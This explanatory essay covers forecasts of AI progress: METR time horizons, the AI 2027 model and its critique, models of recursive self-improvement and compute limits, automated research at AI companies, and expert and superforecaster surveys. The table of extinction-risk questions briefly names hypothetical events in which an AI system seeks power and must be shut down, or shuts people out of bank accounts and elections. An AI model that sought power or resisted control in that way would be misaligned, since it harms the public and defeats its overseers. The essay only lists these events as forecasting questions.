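| Target horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
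| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

Counting from April 2026, AI systems would reach coding tasks one working month long between June 2027 and April 2028, and tasks one working year long between August 2028 and May 2030. Requiring 80% success delays these dates, because the starting point is then 3.1 hours. A working month is 5.8 doublings from there, which would take 23 to 40 months.

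The arithmetic for projecting when AI systems will reach a given time horizon is simple, but someone still has to decide which horizon matters. *METR Time Horizons* extrapolates to six-month horizons in early 2028 and judges that this is "probably enough" for AI companies to speed up their internal research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reconsider their assumptions about long timelines once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks. Both judgments are reasonable, but neither follows from a theory of what AI research requires.

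One argument for a low threshold is that a large project can often be divided into shorter tasks. If every year-long project consisted of week-long tasks with clear instructions, a system with a one-week time horizon could do every task. But someone has to divide up the project, notice when the plan is wrong and remember why an earlier attempt failed. If these are the hard parts of research, the time horizon could exceed a working year without measuring the ability to do them.

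To look for evidence of this problem, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as unclear goals and changing conditions. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. That is encouraging for the extrapolation, although even METR's messier tasks are tidy compared with most jobs. In another study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, work on 18 real programming problems. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when the researchers read a sample of the work that passed, they found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Newer models are much better, but the result shows that a horizon based on automatic scoring can be longer than one based on useful work.

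### The method behind *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast based on time horizons accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published the scenario in April 2025. Its first major milestone was a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecasters used two methods to estimate when it would arrive.

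The first method extended METR's trend to the horizon that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. Each forecaster chose that horizon by judgment and gave a range of values. The second method started with the date when the forecasters expected AI systems to reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long machine learning tasks. They then added time for several gaps between the benchmark and a real job, where an engineer has to handle large bodies of code, work without a score to guide each attempt, manage several projects at once and know a particular company's tools. They also added time for gaps they might have overlooked.

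This method addresses the objection that benchmarks are easier than jobs by estimating the difference in time. But those estimates were also judgments. A reader who thinks the main difficulty of research is working without a score could replace a gap of several months with one of ten years, and the longer gap would still be consistent with the RE-Bench data.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. The main target was the assumption that the horizon might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24 and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

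4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. The threshold then matters much less than it seems to, because even a horizon of a thousand years arrives within 40 months. The starting point has little influence either. A system with a horizon of one minute would also reach infinity in 40 months, provided its first doubling took four.

The forecasters had a reason to expect faster doublings. Someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, since the longer project requires few new skills. A system as capable as a person might therefore have no maximum horizon. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, or that the speedup has already begun. titotal also argued that the model's curve fitted past horizons poorly, and that the second method's simulation didn't really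 use the RE-Bench trend that the forecasters had fitted.

The forecasters accepted some of these criticisms, corrected errors and gave later dates. In December 2025 they published a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It relates the time horizon to growth in effective computation instead of to the calendar, and treats the automation of coding and of research judgment as separate stages. This represents the argument better, because slower growth in computation now leads to later forecast dates. The model still requires someone to choose the time horizon at which coding counts as automated.

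### An audit of the evidence

Relating horizons to computation requires data on both for the same systems. The biotechnologist and AI consultant Fabricio Costa tried to build a forecast from public data but couldn't do so without strong additional assumptions. Of the 62 systems he selected for *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), 43 had an estimate of training computation and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both.

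Every open-weight model in the sample (one whose parameters anyone can download) had an estimate of its training computation, but none had a METR horizon. Most of the closed models had a horizon, but developers often kept their training computation secret, and no closed model released in 2026 had an estimate. A line drawn through the seven complete cases can't show whether computation, algorithms or data lengthened the horizon, because all three improved over the same years. Forecasters who expect spending on computation to slow down need to separate these causes.

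Part of an apparent acceleration can come from revising the test. METR revised its collection of tasks in January 2026 and measured seven systems on both versions. Costa also compared these results and found that systems one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. At that ratio, a trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the systems. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the ratio is imprecise and could be as low as 1.02 or as high as 1.39.

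METR also supplied 73% of the quantitative results in the audit. Measurements by one organization, using the same tasks and methods, can share the same errors, so they don't confirm one another as results from independent groups would. The audit is also limited because it is the unreviewed work of one author, who chose the systems for a particular purpose. He concludes that a forecast with a date depends on a particular version of a particular measurement, which forecasters should state, but not that forecasting is impossible.

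### When progress feeds on itself

Suppose that AI systems do reach the point of automating AI research. Whether this leads to an explosion of progress or only a faster version of what is already happening depends on how research responds to extra effort. Economists often describe research with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, here the quality of AI software, and R is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ sets how earlier progress affects later progress. Better tools raise φ, and finding the easy ideas first lowers it.

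While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do it, R depends on A. In the simplest case, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort, for example because the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. With suitable units, R = A, and the equation becomes

rate of improvement = A^φ × A^λ = A^(φ + λ)

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

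growth rate = A^(φ + λ − 1)

If φ + λ is greater than one, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. If the sum is exactly one, the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If it is less than one, the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The ratio between one doubling time and the next is 2^(1 − φ − λ). If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take:

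| φ + λ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

In the last row, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in about 46 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that in any finite system, such growth normally slows into an S-shaped curve long before that. They say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin for AI research.

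The threshold at one resembles k in a nuclear chain reaction, but researchers can't measure the sum directly as Fermi measured k. Instead, they estimate how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort over the long run. In the equation, that number is

r = λ / (1 − φ)

When φ is below one, r is greater than one exactly when φ + λ is. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the two-year doubling of transistors on a chip required about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort for about 21 doublings of the technology, so r was about five even though new ideas had become much harder to find. There was no explosion because better chips didn't automatically produce more chip researchers.

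In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value suggests acceleration, but the range includes both fast acceleration and a rapid slowdown. The estimate is uncertain partly because past algorithmic progress came with large increases in computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of that progress extra researchers would have produced alone.

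### What could slow the loop

Researchers also need computers. If automated researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, they may spend most of their time waiting for their experiments to run. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above one, many researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computers by designing better experiments or reasoning more carefully about the results, but when it is below one, they can't.

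A common formula in economics shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers and computers start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and adding more researchers could never more than double it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity using two models. In the basic model, which counts all the computing power available for research, the elasticity is above one, which allows an explosion driven by software alone if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. The second model is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest systems. There the elasticity is below one, which rules out such an explosion. The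 answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, and researchers disagree about that.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests that the answer varies across parts of AI development. Agents can cheaply try thousands of changes to a prompt or a harness and keep whatever works. Pre-training is harder to improve this way because testing an idea at full scale takes a long, expensive run. The estimates behind this comparison are rough, and the article calls its diagrams "very heuristic", but the distinction is sensible. Automated research could improve harnesses quickly and soon exhaust the gains they offer.

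Another constraint is the generation time, which is how long it takes to use one AI system to develop the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity on a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve the technology by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year the technology is 1,024 times better, and growth is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. The paper argues that economic models have made growth toward infinity look easier than it is.

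Automated research could still matter if φ + λ is not greater than 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, for a sum of 0.8, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Progress immediately becomes about three times as fast. Each later doubling of the technology takes about 15% longer than the one before, so progress slows to its original rate after roughly eight doublings. If AGI were fewer than eight doublings away, automated research could reach it much sooner than people would have, even though the speedup would eventually fade.

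*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether harder-to-find ideas or limited computing power would block the feedback loop. An obvious experiment is for a company to give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. The company would learn something about the elasticity, although results for small teams of people might not apply to thousands of automated researchers.

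### Measuring automation inside the companies

AI companies now publish figures on the share of their research that AI systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who led it.

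OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, a model that can advance AI research itself.

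Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter was, but companies presumably automated the easiest tasks first. Also, the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the company's models improve.

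The best evidence on that question comes from METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. They reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

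METR based the public version of this estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, which by itself would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

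These figures depend heavily on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handles the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The last figure may be lower because Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors and so improved faster than the best models overall. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

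AI progress had also sped up earlier, for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. People can speed up progress without a feedback loop by inventing a better training method, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR had access to internal data that could help separate these causes, but readers of its public report mostly don't have that access.

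Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important part of the argument. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several possible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not settle the matter.

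### Why a twelvefold gain might only double progress

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already recommended in May that Anthropic survey more people, change the wording and allow more precise answers.

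People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterward believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI systems have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI tools affect programmers' speed in 2026, but the programmers' mistaken impressions are still a reason to distrust the polls.

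Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain in individual work could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Suppose AI makes 55% of research work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other 45%. The time needed falls to

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was, so the whole process is twice as fast. If AI did its 55% instantly, the process would still be only about 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration would then depend on automating the remaining 45%, which might include choosing what to investigate and waiting for large training runs. Better performance on tasks that AI already does would hardly help.

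METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months, and found no evidence of any. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the evidence showed that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Anthropic chose these thresholds to decide when to take precautions, so crossing one shows that AI has become important to research, but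 not that φ + λ is greater than one.

A doubling of the pace could come from a temporary boost or a self-sustaining loop. While a company is automating more of its work each month, research effort can grow faster than the software improves, so progress speeds up for a time even if φ + λ is only 0.8. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating after most of the work has been automated, and no company has reached that stage.

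### From automated research to general ability

Even very fast AI research might improve only what researchers can measure. An automated researcher tries a change, checks the result and keeps the change if it helps. Like reinforcement learning, this method works best where results are easy to check. If automated research mostly made AI systems better at programming and mathematics, benchmark scores could rise very quickly while other abilities lagged behind.

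There is some evidence of such a pattern. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two measurements of Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates on Epoch's index put it roughly on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other tasks for agents, and he considers these skills more important for starting a feedback loop. But if he is right about the difference, progress accelerated most in the work that is easiest to check. METR also warns that Anthropic's index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement, but adds that the index could understate the improvement if automation speeds up research further.

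The comparison is inconclusive. Anthropic may have concentrated on programming because customers pay for it, in which case the pattern reflects the company's priorities rather than a limit on automated research. Anthropic also keeps the contents of its index private, so outsiders can only guess why the two measurements differ.

There is also good reason to expect broader gains. An automated researcher that found a way to reduce the pre-training loss with much less compute would probably improve performance in many subjects at once, as earlier reductions did. Researchers can also measure some of the abilities that current systems lack, such as how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game or whether it remembers a correction a week later.

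Many other abilities can be tested, but only slowly. A company can find out whether a business strategy worked by waiting a few years, so a loop that depends on such results can repeat only that often, however quickly the automated researchers think. Simulations might shorten the wait, but only if they resemble the world closely enough, which someone would also have to check. So progress could be extremely fast in mathematics and much slower in management or experimental biology, with no fixed boundary between what AI can and can't learn.

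If current methods aren't enough, automated researchers would also need the kind of insight that solves Roitblat's checkerboard puzzle. No one understands how people find such ideas, but a system that tries many lines of thought might find them too. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That describes the systems of October 2026, and METR's findings give no strong reason to expect it to stay true for long.

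An AI system proposing a new training method on its own would be a more informative milestone than another doubling of the time horizon, if the method improved abilities that neither the system nor its developers had been measuring. Independent researchers could check this by testing the resulting model on private tasks they had prepared before the method existed. Success would be direct evidence for the final step in the argument, that automated research leads to general ability.

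## Whether recent advances have moved the forecasts

If an AI system invented such a training method, forecasters would have to decide how much sooner to expect AGI. They already face that decision after every record score, usually with less evidence. Researchers can ask people beforehand how a particular result would change their estimates, or compare the estimates people gave before and after it.

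### Asking before the result

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of one event given that another has or has not happened. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, used such forecasts in *Conditional Trees* (2024) to find out which near-term events would most change people's minds about the risk of human extinction from AI before 2100. The same method would work for forecasts of AGI.

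The researchers first interviewed 24 people. Three were superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and the other 21 were experts on AI or on threats to humanity's survival. In about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction and then looked for events that would raise the estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a nearer date, such as 2030. Each person then picked the best candidate and said what their estimate would become if it happened. The Institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions.

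The interviews produced 75 questions, which the staff worded precisely enough to be settled later. Eight superforecasters answered all 75, spending about a minute on each. The staff then chose a much shorter list, based partly on those answers, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each.

The answers had to obey the rule that expected shifts cancel out, so if an event would raise an estimate, its absence must lower it. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. This person gave a 0.5% chance to an event in which AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or homes by 2030, and thought extinction would be 10% likely if that happened. If x is the estimate after no such event, then

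0.1% = 0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × x

which makes x about 0.05%. So if 2030 passes without the event, this person should halve their estimate.

For the same reason, anyone who already expects next year's results to raise their estimate of AGI soon, on balance, should raise it today.

To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is

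H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the person is sure. A question's score is the expected fall in H, as a percentage of its present value. An answer that settled the matter completely would score 100%.

For example, a skeptic might give AGI within ten years a 20% chance. A milestone with even odds of success scores 1.6% if success would raise this estimate to 25% and failure would lower it to 15%. If the skeptic is 95% sure of success, and failure would lower the estimate to 10%, the milestone scores only 0.4%. A milestone can therefore score badly because it would barely change the estimate, or because hardly anyone doubts that it will happen.

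These are the average scores for some of the questions about extinction:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections or homes | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
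| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, machines reach parity with human intelligence | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2030, an AI passes a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The superforecasters found questions about visible harm most informative, while the experts learned most from whether anyone had aligned a very capable system. The superforecasters gave machines a 53% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, but said that reaching this milestone would hardly change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

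Parity with human intelligence is close to AGI, so these superforecasters were doubting the step from capable AI to extinction. Their doubt does not show that milestones are weak evidence about AGI. A study of AGI forecasts would need its own list of questions, and the Turing test might rank higher on it.

The scores are rough. Among superforecasters, the question with the second-highest score got most of it from one person, who would have raised their estimate a hundredfold. No difference between any two questions' scores was statistically significant. Several months later, seven of the superforecasters answered again, and their average estimate of the probability of extinction had risen from 0.25% to 0.94% because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues thought recent events, or just the exercise of thinking through scenarios, might explain this. The rise was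 larger than the change most of the questions were supposed to produce.

Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. People choose questions on these sites partly because the events interest them, so a milestone can attract hundreds of forecasts even if reaching it would change few minds.

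The Institute also worked on a pilot study more closely related to AGI (METR, 2025). Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters considered hypothetical test results. In one case, AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and the participants estimated the chance that AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. This question concerns one step in the argument from automated research to AGI, so people who disagree about AGI can use it to find out whether they disagree about that step.

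### How the dates have moved

Forecasts from different years can be compared only if they are about the same event. For this reason, AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, kept its questions nearly unchanged.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used the stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 37 years. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers responded, and the forecast date for a 50% chance was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

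The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that regularly answers new questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organizations. The Institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor it replaces.

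The group behind *AI 2027* forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group's dates moved later during 2025 but have since moved slightly earlier, and that better models and evidence have made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

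| Forecasters | Target | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 (asked in 2022), 2047 (October 2023), 2042 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed list of tests | August 2028 (as of July 2026), later than the date in August 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (April–May 2026), assuming it happens before 2100 |
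| AI Futures group | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human software engineers | Later dates during 2025, then slightly earlier ones in 2026 |

The researchers' forecast dates moved most. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the first two surveys, which could plausibly explain much of the change. The surveys can't confirm this, because many other things happened in the same period and the respondents were not all the same people.

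The panel's date of 2050 is three years later than the researchers' 2047, but it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these chances to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. Removing the assumption therefore moves the 50% date several years later, to around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions.

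The Metaculus date got later while AI systems improved, which may be partly because of what the question requires. One system must pass a kind of Turing test, a version of the Winograd challenge and a mathematics exam, and succeed at an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Someone has to run these tests, and a developer with a much more capable model has little reason to do so.

Forecast dates also move later simply because time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving is then always about 3.1 years away. After a year without AGI, that date is a year later, though the forecaster has learned nothing discouraging about how AI is developing. A date that moves only six months later over a year could even reflect encouraging news about AI development. The AI Impacts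 dates moved earlier in 2023 despite this effect, which makes the change more impressive.

Asking the same people twice avoids the problem of changing samples, and the panel did this for a related question about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents used a ten-point scale that Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, devised for ranking technologies, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

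These increases are modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. The panel had become somewhat more impressed with AI, but this doesn't show that it expected AGI sooner, because AI could be as important as electricity without being general.

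### FrontierMath and what forecasters expected

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Murphy and colleagues compare the problems to ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. When Epoch introduced the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%.

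The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If errors were equally common in Tier 4, and each one made it impossible to get credit for a correct solution, then a system that scored 5% was solving about 9% of the sound problems (5 / 0.58).

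Several groups had forecast scores on the easier tiers:

| Forecasters | For when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 people in the AI Digest survey | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 15 Metaculus users, by February 2025 | End of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| 22 Metaculus users, later estimate | End of 2025 | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| Experts on the Institute's panel | 2030 | 75% | open |
| Members of the public on the panel | 2030 | 50% | open |

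Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes the survey run by the website AI Digest. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3, so the median forecast of 40% was impressive. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) shows a much higher estimate in early 2025 and a final estimate of 42.4%. So these forecasters did not underestimate AI progress in mathematics during 2025, and some overestimated it.

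The panel's longer-range forecast has been less accurate. Only 23% of its experts expected a score of at least 90% on the first three tiers by 2030. Astra scored 97.6% on harder problems, and a system that can solve nearly all of those can presumably solve most of the easier ones. If so, AI passed the median expert's 2030 forecast about four years early.

The panel has been too cautious on other tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, would be 14%. GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The Institute concluded that experts were probably underestimating progress on benchmarks.

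The panel was similarly cautious in forecasting METR's time horizons. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR published a value of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, or 10 to 17 months at the rates METR has measured, so the horizon would reach eight hours in 2027 if the trend held. The trend could slow, but it would have to slow a lot, and soon, for the experts' date to be right.

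None of this shows how Astra's September score affected forecasts of AGI, because the panel answered in April and May 2026 and the Metaculus date is from July. The panel's later answers will be more useful, provided the Institute repeats its AGI question word for word.

### Why a surprising score may not change an AGI date

A person can be badly wrong about a benchmark and reasonably keep the same forecast for AGI. The best reason to do so is doubt that benchmark scores are closely linked to AGI. Epoch's analysis contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how well benchmark scores measure progress toward AGI. If Erdil is right, scores could rise as quickly as Lifland expects and AGI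 could still take decades.

The AI Digest survey gives this explanation some support. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than people who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight advantage could easily be chance. The benchmark results of 2025 were therefore poor evidence about which group's timeline was right.

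Revenue is harder to dismiss. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, but even the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have raised the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion. Critics often say that models do better on tests than at useful work, yet even these optimists underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. However, companies can earn a lot from a system that is very good at programming and little else, so revenue isn't a direct measure of generality either.

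Forecasts also depend on the terms of the question. Under the panel's definition, a system that outperformed strong professionals in every non-physical occupation except one would not be AGI. AI's record in mathematics is little evidence of how soon it will master whichever occupation turns out to be last. A majority of the panel also has to agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster must predict the panelists' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2032 could, without contradiction, forecast AGI under these terms for 2050.

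The less flattering explanation is that people change their minds too little. One sign would be a long run of surprises in the same direction, since results should exceed the panel's medians about half the time if those medians were well calibrated. On mathematics, programming contests and time horizons, AI progress was faster than the median expert expected or is on course to be. But one improvement in training methods could raise all three, so they are weaker evidence than three independent surprises would be.

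Conditional forecasts could help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that in 2025 the panel had also asked for an AGI date on the assumption that AI would solve nearly all of Tier 4 by September 2026. An expert who doubted the link would have given about the same date as without the assumption, and would have no reason to change it now. An expert whose conditional date was five years earlier than their original date, but who kept the original after Astra's result, couldn't explain this by saying the result was irrelevant. They might, however, have learned something discouraging in the meantime.

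### How reliable the dates are

Nobody has a track record of correct AGI forecasts, because no such forecast has come true and no widely accepted deadline has passed. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, they will have been right to think it unlikely, but almost everyone else thought so too.

The nearest substitute for a track record on AGI forecasts is one on shorter-term questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on long-term risks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their answers to 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. That gives no strong reason to prefer either group's date for AGI, and accuracy over three years might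 not carry over to forecasts over thirty years.

Small changes of wording can shift forecasts more than years of progress. In a survey of researchers who had published at two major conferences in 2015, the median forecast was 44 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 121 years for machines to be able to replace people in every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps people asked about occupations think of a surgeon or a priest, while people asked about tasks think of something like translating a letter.

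A fixed bias matters less for comparisons over time, because it affects both forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for all tasks moved earlier by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. Both shifts suggest that researchers had come to expect faster progress, but how much faster depends on which question they were asked.

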